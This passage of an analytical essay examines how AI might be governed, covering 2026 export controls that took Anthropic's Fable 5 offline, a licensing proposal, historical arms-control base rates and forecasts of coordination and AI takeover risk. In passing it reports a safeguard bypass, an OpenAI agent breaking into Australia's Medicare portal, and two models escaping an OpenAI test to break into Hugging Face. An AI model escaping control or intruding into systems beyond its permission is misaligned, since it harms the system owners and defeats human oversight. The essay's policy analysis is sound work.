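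The government's best reply is that foreign companies could use a model's answers to train their own models, which is called distillation. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as an export of this kind.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) was more sympathetic and called the authority plausible, because export rules cover information needed to develop controlled items, which could include a model's instructions for building a cyberweapon. But it also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, a week before Commerce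 lifted the controls.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day after 19 days offline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had trained a new filter that over 99% of the time stopped the reported method of getting round its safeguards, but also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

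An administration that disliked regulation got the two models taken offline within hours and won lasting concessions within three weeks. This case is evidence against the claim that governments are always too slow, but it supports the premise less than it first appears to.

The US government acted only after the models were on sale. It had a chance to object earlier, because US officials and the British institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The method that alarmed the government came from researchers at Amazon.

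The danger is also disputed. Sacks said the method made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only minor flaws, which weaker models could also find, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic also said the US testing centre had since called both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but the centre no longer publishes its assessments, so outsiders can't easily check this. If Anthropic is right, the government was willing and able to act quickly but lacked the knowledge to judge the danger, and it switched off a model that was no more dangerous in this respect than others it left alone.

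Export controls are also poorly suited to stopping a dangerous model, because they apply to foreigners. This one stopped Americans from using Fable only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig already advises companies to find out which of their users are foreign nationals. Once developers can check this reliably, the same letter would leave a dangerous model running for everyone else in the United States. The letter also didn't cover other companies' systems. A week into the suspension, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, and no government knew about it for months.

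The case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 supports the premise better in one way, because the government acted before the full launch. On 26 June OpenAI said it had limited the model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that officials had decided the model's abilities resembled those behind the Anthropic restrictions. OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its best product overnight, so a request was probably enough.

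But the request applied only to customers, and OpenAI kept testing its models internally. In July, two models escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pre-release review would not have covered it.

### Testing AI models like aircraft

Rozenshtein left open whether the United States should license frontier models, but argued that if the government is going to switch them on and off, Congress has to set clear standards and a process. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under such a law. Amodei had proposed one in his June essay, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before airlines may fly them. Developers would have to let a qualified outsider test any model above a certain amount of training compute for four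 risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could do the testing itself or authorise and inspect private testers, and could then block the model's deployment. The law would limit this power to those four risks and guard against political favouritism.

This would fix much of what went wrong in June. Testing would come before release, developers would know the standard in advance, and the government's power would no longer depend on whether a chatbot's answer is an export. It would also cover every developer above the threshold, so no company would fall behind its competitors by being careful. But the threshold would have to be low, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations.

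Governments can't take as long to review AI models as they do to certify aircraft. The FAA typically takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, and a delay that long would amount to a ban on new AI models. A month of testing, the longest that the voluntary review allows, would fit the pace of releases but would miss more dangerous models than a longer review. Suppose that one new model in 20 is dangerous and that a month of tests catches 80% of the dangerous ones. If developers submit ten models a year, testing reduces the yearly chance that at least one dangerous model gets through from 40% to about 10%. That would be a great improvement if a missed model caused the equivalent of a plane crash, but not nearly good enough if it caused the permanent loss of control over AI.

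Aviation also became safe largely because investigators studied thousands of accidents. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and grounded the aircraft in March 2019 only after two crashes had killed 346 people. Amodei accepts that the comparison with aviation may not last, and writes that governments may need harsher measures if AI comes to look more like nuclear material than like aeroplanes.

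His proposal is weakest on internal use. Blocking a release stops customers from using a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. But a model can escape control or speed up AI research inside the company before anyone applies to release it. Aviation is stricter, since a manufacturer needs an experimental certificate before flying a prototype. An equivalent rule for AI would require a test before the developer's own staff could use a new model in their work. In November Amodei moved partway towards this by asking Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

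All of this would require Congress to act, and the White House has been building a looser arrangement. In October, Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The force is supposed to put the White House Accord into practice, and may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). American stockbrokers have a similar body, FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. It can do this because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, but no law requires AI developers to join such a body.

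## How often have states limited a dangerous technology before it did harm?

Most safety rules follow accidents, so an AI law or treaty that came before a catastrophe would be an exception. The base rate for states limiting other dangerous technologies before they did harm can be anything from 20% to almost 90%, depending on what one counts.

### Twelve cases and five ways to count them

"Technology" can mean only a device or method, such as a laser or gene editing, or it can also include putting an existing device somewhere new, such as a nuclear bomb on the sea floor. A limit can be a treaty, a national law or a promise among scientists. It comes before harm if nobody has yet used the technology to hurt people. Success can mean that most parties keep the limit, or that there is no known breach.

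Experts who make these choices differently can count the same case as a success or a failure. In the 1970s and 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union held back from an all-out race in anti-satellite weapons. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, count this case as a success because the two countries showed restraint without a treaty. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, call it a failure because three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 ended without an agreement.

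The twelve cases below often come up in debates about AI or resemble it in some way, so they aren't a random sample.

| Case | Harm beforehand | What parties would give up | Verification | Holdouts | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | The most powerful weapon in existence | International ownership and inspection | Soviet Union | Never adopted |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | None | Bases and tests of little military value | Inspection of any station | None that matter | No known breach |
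| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | None | Nuclear weapons in orbit, bases on the Moon | Mostly each side's own surveillance | No main space power | No known breach |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | None | Nuclear weapons fixed to the sea floor | Observation by other members | France | No known breach |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Japanese attacks in China | Weapons of uncertain military value | None | Israel | Huge secret Soviet programme |
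| Asilomar pause on recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | None | Seven months of some experiments | Colleagues, funders and journals | None known | No known breach |
| ENMOD, against hostile weather and environmental modification, 1977 | US cloud seeding in Vietnam, with unclear effects | Unreliable weapons | None | France | No known breach |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | No confirmed attacks | A weapon with close substitutes | None | No leading power today | No confirmed breach |
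| Human reproductive cloning, from 1997 | None | Little | National laws | No global treaty | No confirmed birth |
| Germline editing (changes that children inherit), from 2015 | None | Possible medical uses | National laws | No global treaty | Broken in China in 2018 |
| Autonomous weapons, talks from 2014 | None when talks began | A large military advantage | None agreed | Russia and the United States, among others | No treaty in the first ten years |
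| Mirror life (bacteria built from mirror-image molecules), from 2024 | None | Possible medical uses | None yet | Unknown | Too early to judge |

Leaving out mirror life, there are eleven cases to count. Each row of the next table adds a condition to the one before.

| What counts as success | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most parties have kept some declared limit | 9 of 11 | 82% |
| Also, nobody had used the technology to hurt people beforehand | 7 of 8 | 88% |
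| Also, there is no known breach | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Also, the leading states accepted the limit in a binding treaty | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Also, the limit covers a technology rather than a place | 1 of 5 | 20% |

If states must have acted before a technology did harm, atomic bombs, biological weapons and weather modification do not count, because armies had already used them. If a single breach counts as failure, the limits on germline editing failed in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins. Scientists' promises and national laws do not count if the limit must be a binding treaty. The treaties on Antarctica, space and the seabed do not count either, because they restrict where states may put weapons but not which weapons they may build.

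The final figure of 20% depends on one case, blinding lasers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences before anyone had used them in war, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Adding it would make the count 2 of 6 or 1 of 6, depending on whether thirty years is long enough to count as a success. Five cases are also too few to estimate the underlying rate with any precision. If the true rate were 50%, there would be at most one success in five cases 19% of the time. If it were 5%, there would be at least one success 23% of the time.

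### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Officials and scientists under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had concluded that inspectors alone could not stop states from building bombs, because a peaceful nuclear programme needs much of the same material and equipment. They proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Any government that mined uranium on its own would then be breaking the rules, so inspectors wouldn't have to work out what the uranium was for.

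The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. His version barred any country from vetoing the punishment of a violator and let the United States keep its bombs until the authority was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls separately.

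Each side had good reason to reject the other's order. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and revealed its uranium while the Americans still had bombs. If the arrangement had then collapsed, the Americans would have had a monopoly and a list of Soviet sites. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The Soviet Union was in fact building one in secret. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

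The offer gives some encouragement to people who want international control of AI. A history of these proposals in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* concludes that radical ideas can become official policy when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics seem to be in crisis. Both conditions could hold for AI. But in 1946 the two governments had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and still couldn't agree on who should go first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Zaidi and Dafoe's warning about drawing lessons from a single case. It is hard to know whether a better sequence would have saved the plan or Stalin would have refused any version.

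### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable, the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and cheap germ weapons would mostly have helped weaker countries. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

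The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention. Soon after signing it, the government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. A defector described the programme to the British in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

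Scharre and Lamberth still class the convention as "generally successful, with some exceptions". *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that such agreements matter even when a member violates them. It notes that only Syria has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and that scientists could not admit to working on them. This seems right about the spread and open use of the weapons, and few people would want to give up the ban. But states might have to detect a breakout from an AI agreement within months. If one of the two leading powers could cheat for 17 years, as the Soviet Union did, the agreement would give the other no protection.

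### The Asilomar pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

In February 1975 about 140 scientists, including some from the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California. They replaced the pause with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and kept the ban only on the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued official guidelines in 1976. It began to relax them a few years later, as scientists became more confident that most of the work was safe.

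The people with the most to gain from this research stopped it themselves, before any accident and without a law, which makes the pause an attractive precedent for AI developers. But they gave up much less than AI companies would, because the pause lasted seven months and nobody was selling a product yet. Most of the scientists also depended on funders and journals that could refuse to support anyone who ignored the pause.

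Scientists racing to copy the insulin gene soon broke the rules that replaced the pause. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, competing with one at Harvard, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet approved for such work. The researchers destroyed the results and started again with approved material. Meanwhile, Biopreparat, a secret military programme that a promise among academic scientists couldn't restrain, was using the new methods to make more dangerous germs.

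### The ban on blinding lasers

By 1995 lasers that could permanently blind soldiers were close to deployment. A Chinese company was advertising a portable one at arms fairs, and the US Army was preparing to buy its own. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against such weapons. That October, states adopted a ban and the Pentagon cancelled the Army's laser. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the ban, which has lasted three decades without inspectors.

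The ban on laser weapons covers only those specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle an enemy for a moment. Scharre and Lamberth think this narrowness explains much of the ban's success, since a dazzler has a similar effect on the battlefield. They also think a ban on a new weapon is more likely to last if it is defined by the weapon's purpose rather than by technical details, which change. They admit that the reasoning behind the ban is odd, since soldiers may still kill the people they aren't allowed to blind, but states agreed to it anyway.

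Governments stopped blinding lasers after engineers had built them, which is encouraging for AI. But few generals thought these weapons would decide a war.

### What the record leaves out

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They give no verdict on three, and judge 26 of the other 41 (63%) at least largely successful. Any such list probably overstates how often attempts succeed, because failed proposals leave fewer records than treaties.

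Their list leaves out five failures: the Baruch Plan, a 1964 proposal to freeze missile numbers, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons, each counted as a separate attempt. Adding them lowers the success rate to 57%. If there was one forgotten failure for every attempt on the list, the true rate would be 32%. Nobody knows how many forgotten failures there were, but historians would rarely learn of a proposal that was dropped inside a foreign ministry.

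States also tend to ban what they don't want. The United States gave up biological weapons three years before the convention, and renounced weather warfare in 1972, five years before ENMOD. The treaties didn't make the United States stop in these cases, though a treaty may still keep a government from changing its mind. Of the nine limits that most parties kept, only two, Asilomar and the ban on blinding lasers, have good evidence that they stopped work people were about to do. Counting only those two gives 2 of 11, or 18%. The other seven may also have prevented something, but that is hard to show.

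Another bias makes the record look worse than it was, because people remember the weapons that appeared and forget the ones that nobody built, as Matthijs Maas (2022) points out in *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*. The physicist Edward Teller wanted a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it never got past the design stage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned "death dust", a radioactive poison, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Someone who counted only agreements would record death dust as a failure, although nobody acquired the weapon.

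### The hopeful and the sceptical reading

Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of states, companies or scientists delaying or abandoning a technology. Many need further research, and some look doubtful. For example, he suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early 1900s partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation. He acknowledges that governments often dropped projects because of cost or infighting. He concludes only that people should be slightly more optimistic about restraint than they usually are, and that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past.

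His best evidence is probably nuclear weapons. He counts 31 to 38 states that started or considered a weapons programme. Ten built bombs of their own, including South Africa, which later dismantled them, so between 68% and 74% never built one. Many of those states, though, had allies that protected or pressured them, and the United States and the Soviet Union, which led the race, never gave up their weapons. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence that states behind in a race will hold back than that the leaders will.

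Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that if people fear someone will build a machine that destroys humanity, they should at least consider trying to prevent it. AI Impacts, the research group she co-founded, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. To exclude technologies that nobody wanted, the project counts a case only if somebody expected to gain a lot from a technology and held back because it would harm others. One candidate is geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate), which the group estimates would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, also draws on case studies of nuclear power and of trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

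These cases show that people can turn down very large benefits. However, a country that decides against cooling the planet doesn't fall behind a rival that cools it, since both get the cooler climate. AI is harder to turn down because a country that refuses it may also lose power to one that develops it.

Sceptics often use a different denominator. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman call arms control "exceedingly rare". They compare it with everything states have armed themselves with, whereas Scharre and Lamberth count only attempts to set a limit. Both can be right if states succeed fairly often when they try, but try mainly when they expect to succeed.

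Vaynman and Volpe argue that states have the most trouble controlling technologies that armies and businesses use widely and whose military and civilian uses look alike. States then need intrusive inspections to catch cheating, but inspectors would see too many other secrets. They call this a "dead zone" and find five cases in it: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

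They expect AI to fall in the dead zone as well, which would suggest a rate of 1 in 5. The appendix by Vaynman and Volpe also gives ten examples of technologies that have the same two features but aren't weapons in themselves, including semiconductors and powerful computers. No international agreement limits any of them, so counting them would lower the rate to 1 in 15. The authors rightly leave them out, because states had little to gain from limiting electricity or railways. States would have much more to gain from limiting AI if it could escape human control.

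Other sceptics think even a successful negotiation would be a mistake. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, rejects the idea that arms control generally improves political relations, and argues that American officials make agreements that opponents exploit. The Soviet germ programme is a good example, since Moscow built up its weapons after Washington had destroyed its own. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, apply this scepticism to AI, which they expect to make states much more powerful. Their conclusion depends on how dangerous an unlimited race would be, as well as on the history.

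When leading states badly want a dangerous technology, the base rate for limiting it before it does harm is probably below 20%, though there are too few cases to say how far below. The only success in the strictest count involved a weapon those states could easily do without, and the list of failures is incomplete.

### What AI shares with the lasting cases, and what it lacks

As in the cases where limits lasted, only a few countries lead in AI. The United States and China have most of the leading developers, and Scharre and Lamberth find that limits work better when fewer countries have to agree. Experts have also warned about AI early, as they did about recombinant DNA and mirror life. No army depends on superintelligence yet, so states could renounce it without dismantling anything they rely on.

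The main difference is that limiting AI would mean giving up more. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with earlier weapons and finds that biological and chemical weapons had limited strategic value and that the economic incentives to build nuclear weapons were weak. AI promises both military and economic power. Maas adds that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and yielded no profitable products along the way. AI developers can sell almost every improvement.

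The sacrifice would also grow over time, because members of an AI agreement would give up more medicines and income each year. They would therefore want to know in advance what would let them resume development. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight sets of past agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had served its purpose. That omission was not a serious problem for a ban on bombs in Antarctica, which states can keep forever while giving up almost nothing.

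Parity is another difference. According to an article in War on the Rocks, some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other. A country that thinks it could win a lasting monopoly through AI has less reason to accept parity.

A narrow ban might avoid some of these problems. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed, but argues that states might reveal more of their secrets for a treaty on superintelligence alone, because the benefit would be so large. Such a treaty could work like the laser ban, forbidding one extreme use without restricting the rest of the technology.

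But engineers in 1995 knew which lasers would blind people, while nobody today can say which AI model would be one step short of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, therefore also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). That clause could cover much of the research developers now do to improve their products, so even a ban on superintelligence alone would require them to give up far more than the laser ban did.

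## How likely is coordination once the premises are combined?

Coordination can be unlikely even if each of the five premises is fairly plausible. If each has a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is about 17% (0.7⁵). For an even chance of coordination, each premise would need a probability of about 87%.

These numbers are illustrative, as are any below without a named source. If each premise has a 50% chance of being true, the probability of coordination is 3%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 59%, so people who disagree moderately about each premise can disagree widely about the result. The calculation also assumes that the premises are independent and that coordination needs all of them, and both assumptions are probably false.

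### When one premise makes another more likely

A serious AI accident could frighten the US and Chinese governments at the same time. Suppose such an accident has a 50% chance of happening, and each premise has a 90% chance of being true if it happens and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Each premise then has a 70% chance overall. The chance that all five are true is 31%, compared with 17% if they were independent, because they tend to be true or false together.

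| Premise | Chance, given that the earlier ones are true |
|---|---|
| 1. Same danger | 70% |
| 2. Holding back under doubt | 76% |
| 3. Checking | 81% |
| 4. Holdouts and laggards | 84% |
| 5. Timely government | 87% |

The later figures are higher because each premise that turns out true makes it more likely that the accident has happened. So a forecaster who reaches the third premise should estimate how likely governments would be to admit inspectors if they already feared the same danger and had started to hold back, rather than how likely today's governments are to do so.

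Dependence between the premises can also make coordination less likely. Leaders might agree about the danger only after AI has advanced sharply, when governments have little time left to act. If that lowers the probability of the fifth premise to 30% and the other four stay at 70%, the probability of coordination falls to about 7%.

### Several routes to the same result

Suppose restraint by the companies themselves has a 15% chance of success, limits set by one government 20%, and a treaty between rival states 10%.

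| How the routes are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| All three are independent | 39% |
| A treaty succeeds only where national limits do, and the companies' route is independent | 32% |
| Both weaker routes succeed only where the strongest does | 20% |

The real figure is probably nearer the bottom of this range than the top, because the routes to coordination depend on some of the same conditions. A state can't keep a treaty without binding its own companies, and frightened leaders and reliable inspections would make every route more likely to succeed.

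Having alternatives is still valuable. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions on which Google's safety plan of April 2025 depends, and argues that plans are better when one condition can fail without the rest failing too. But listing enough alternatives can make almost anything look likely, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes as the reverse of making something look unlikely by multiplying too many steps. If ten independent routes each had a 10% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 65%. If all ten required the same change in the White House's position, that chance might be little more than 10%.

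Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of a deal between the United States and China like the one in their scenario at 5% to 20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of his interview in the summer of 2026. Such a deal is a demanding form of coordination, so the chance of any useful agreement should be higher. Still, the estimate is low even though the team badly wants the deal, and it roughly matches the historical base rate for limiting technologies that leading states want.

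### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, or less than 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four. At 50% each, his chance of passing the last two would have been 25%, but bettors on prediction markets put it at 74%.

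Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this case to describe what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks forecasters who multiply the probabilities of successive stages tend to make three mistakes. They judge the late stages without fully accounting for what they would have learned if the early ones had succeeded. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. And they prefer middling probabilities, so every stage they add lowers the final estimate. He recommends never using this method.

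That goes too far. Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work, and Yudkowsky called the estimate ridiculous. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages and could see only one serious route to success. He also pointed out that people often multiply the probabilities of stages to estimate how many potential customers will get through every step of a purchase, and that they do much better this way than by guessing the total directly. But he agreed that it is hard to properly imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened.

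The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so any error must come from the numbers or the choice of stages. Splitting a premise into parts and checking whether the answer changes can reveal such an error. For the parties to see the same danger, they might have to agree on its cause, its likelihood and its timing. Someone who gave the whole premise 70% might also give each part 70%, but the parts then multiply to only 34%. Those estimates contradict each other, since three equally likely parts of a 70% premise must each have a probability of about 89%. The original 70% may have been too high, but the lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

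### Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk

Pessimists about AI have made the same complaint about a low estimate of the danger. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) divided the case for one kind of AI catastrophe into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
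| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This ends with almost all of humanity permanently losing power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10% in May 2022. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

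Like Ord's one in ten, Carlsmith's estimate includes a judgement about coordination. He expected a good number of smaller accidents before any damage on the scale the fourth premise describes, so that premise could be true only if people had responded badly to them. He gave it 65% partly because he was pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change as a reason. A reader who is more hopeful about coordination has reason to lower that number, and probably the 40% for the next premise too.

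Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was far too low and largely blamed the method. He argued that if a forecaster tries to look reasonably uncertain at every step, six steps pull the answer towards 1 in 64 and three steps towards 1 in 8. Soares's own probabilities for a three-step version of the argument were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he tried the six-step version, he got about 69%, and he took the eight-point drop as a sign that he was making the same mistake.

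Soares then applied the method to survival. Suppose that humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and take safety seriously. If these three conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, survival is only 22.5% likely. Soares didn't believe these numbers, but he wanted to show that either outcome looks unlikely when it is assumed to require every one of several conditions.

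Carlsmith answered that humanity may not need all three. For example, mediocre researchers might solve an easy problem. He added that some events do require many things to happen, such as someone being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark just after winning the lottery. This seems right. Forecasters have to argue about which steps are necessary, since a list isn't better just because it is long or short.

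The two also disagreed about coordination. Soares expected people to squander any warning, because he didn't expect governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even after the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but thought that an AI system that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international coordination. Soares conceded that it might, but thought such an accident unlikely because few systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone.

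### The premises behind the pessimistic forecast

The forecast that coordination will fail and disaster will follow also depends on a chain of claims:

1. Developers build AI that could cause a catastrophe before the parties have agreed on limits.
2. Every route to full coordination fails.
3. Partial measures, such as delays and shared safeguards, don't prevent the disaster.
4. Developers in a race fail to make their systems safe.
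5. Nobody contains the failure before it becomes permanent.

If each is 70% likely and we again assume independence, the pessimist's five premises have a combined probability of 17%, the same as the optimist's result. The two forecasts are compatible, because the remaining 66% covers futures with neither coordination nor disaster. But the pessimist's premises are probably linked too. A careless industry would make both the fourth and the fifth more likely, so 17% may be too low.

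The second claim has the best support, since states have rarely limited a technology that the leading powers badly wanted, and the companies' pauses in 2026 were short. People disagree far more about the fourth. In the three-step version of his argument, Carlsmith gave 35% to the claim that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, while Soares gave it 95%. Pessimists who take this claim for granted are as careless as optimists who assume inspections will work. The third claim has probably had the least scrutiny, because many people argue as if the world must either sign a treaty or race at full speed.

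Pessimists can also commit the multiple-stage fallacy. In the imagined dialogue *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, the pessimist argues that dozens of things might change once people can no longer correct an AI system, and that nobody could prepare for all of them. The optimist asks whether this resembles the reasoning the pessimist has mocked in others. It does, unless a single mistake would be fatal, which the pessimist has to show separately.

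*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* suggests that Carlsmith's premises should perhaps describe how people could reach a state in which a catastrophe is very unlikely, rather than how they might avoid one. The same objection counts against optimism about an AI agreement, which has to last until the danger is over. An agreement with a 90% chance of surviving each year has only a 35% chance of lasting ten years.

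### What partial coordination could do

Many outcomes are possible between a full agreement and an unlimited race. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a US president could do nothing, give up some of America's lead to work on safety while staying ahead of China, do that and also sabotage Chinese projects, make a deal, or shut development down.

| Outcome | Chance | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
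| Full agreement | 20% | 10% |
| Partial coordination | 40% | 25% |
| No coordination | 40% | 40% |

On these numbers the overall risk is 28%. A forecaster who counted partial coordination as failure would get 34%. Even a short delay can help if researchers and legislators use the time. A race with fewer developers is usually less dangerous. Rivals can also share some safeguards, such as tests and incident warnings, without slowing down.

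Partial coordination could also lead to more. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress and would slow down too. In August 2026 he told Lawfare that he might regret writing a scenario in which almost nothing important happens until the two countries make a deal. His group, the AI Futures Project, thinks the US government could already require American companies to pace development "with essentially no further preparation".

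A limit that binds only careful developers may do harm. Carlsmith warned that if safety takes substantial resources and coordination is weak, cautious developers fall behind. Suppose a careful developer has a 50% chance of finishing first, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it does and 40% if a careless rival does. The overall risk is 25%. If a new rule halves the careful developer's risk but cuts its chance of finishing first to 20%, the overall risk rises to 33%. If the rivals also slowed down, as they do to some extent in Gan's model, and their risk fell to 25%, the overall risk would fall to 21%.

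A temporary agreement can backfire too. Kokotajlo expects that if a deal collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps 10 or even 100 times as much compute. To prevent this, his team proposes that the rivals destroy the data centres built since the deal. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's chips. Or the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the other side could destroy the sites without killing anyone. Either arrangement would make a collapse less dangerous but the deal harder to sign, because each government would have to give its main rival power over much of its computing.

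### Stating a forecast so that others can check it

Two people can give the same estimate of AI risk and expect completely different things from governments and companies:

| | Chance of coordination | Risk with it | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster who relies on coordination | 80% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Forecaster who thinks AI is fairly safe | 10% | 1% | 11% | 10% |

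If Washington and Beijing broke off their talks and every other route closed, the first person's estimate should triple to 30%, while the second's should rise only to 11%. A forecaster can make the difference visible in five steps:

1. Define coordination precisely enough for others to check. For example, the United States and China both ban training runs above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, for at least five years.
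2. Give separate probabilities for full coordination, partial coordination and none.
3. Estimate the risk of catastrophe in each case.
4. Multiply each probability by its risk, and add the results.
5. Name an event that would change the probabilities in step 2.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) does much of the third step by estimating the risk that AI takes over, which ranges from 7% with the most political will to 75% with almost none. Readers can combine these estimates with their own odds for each level of political will.

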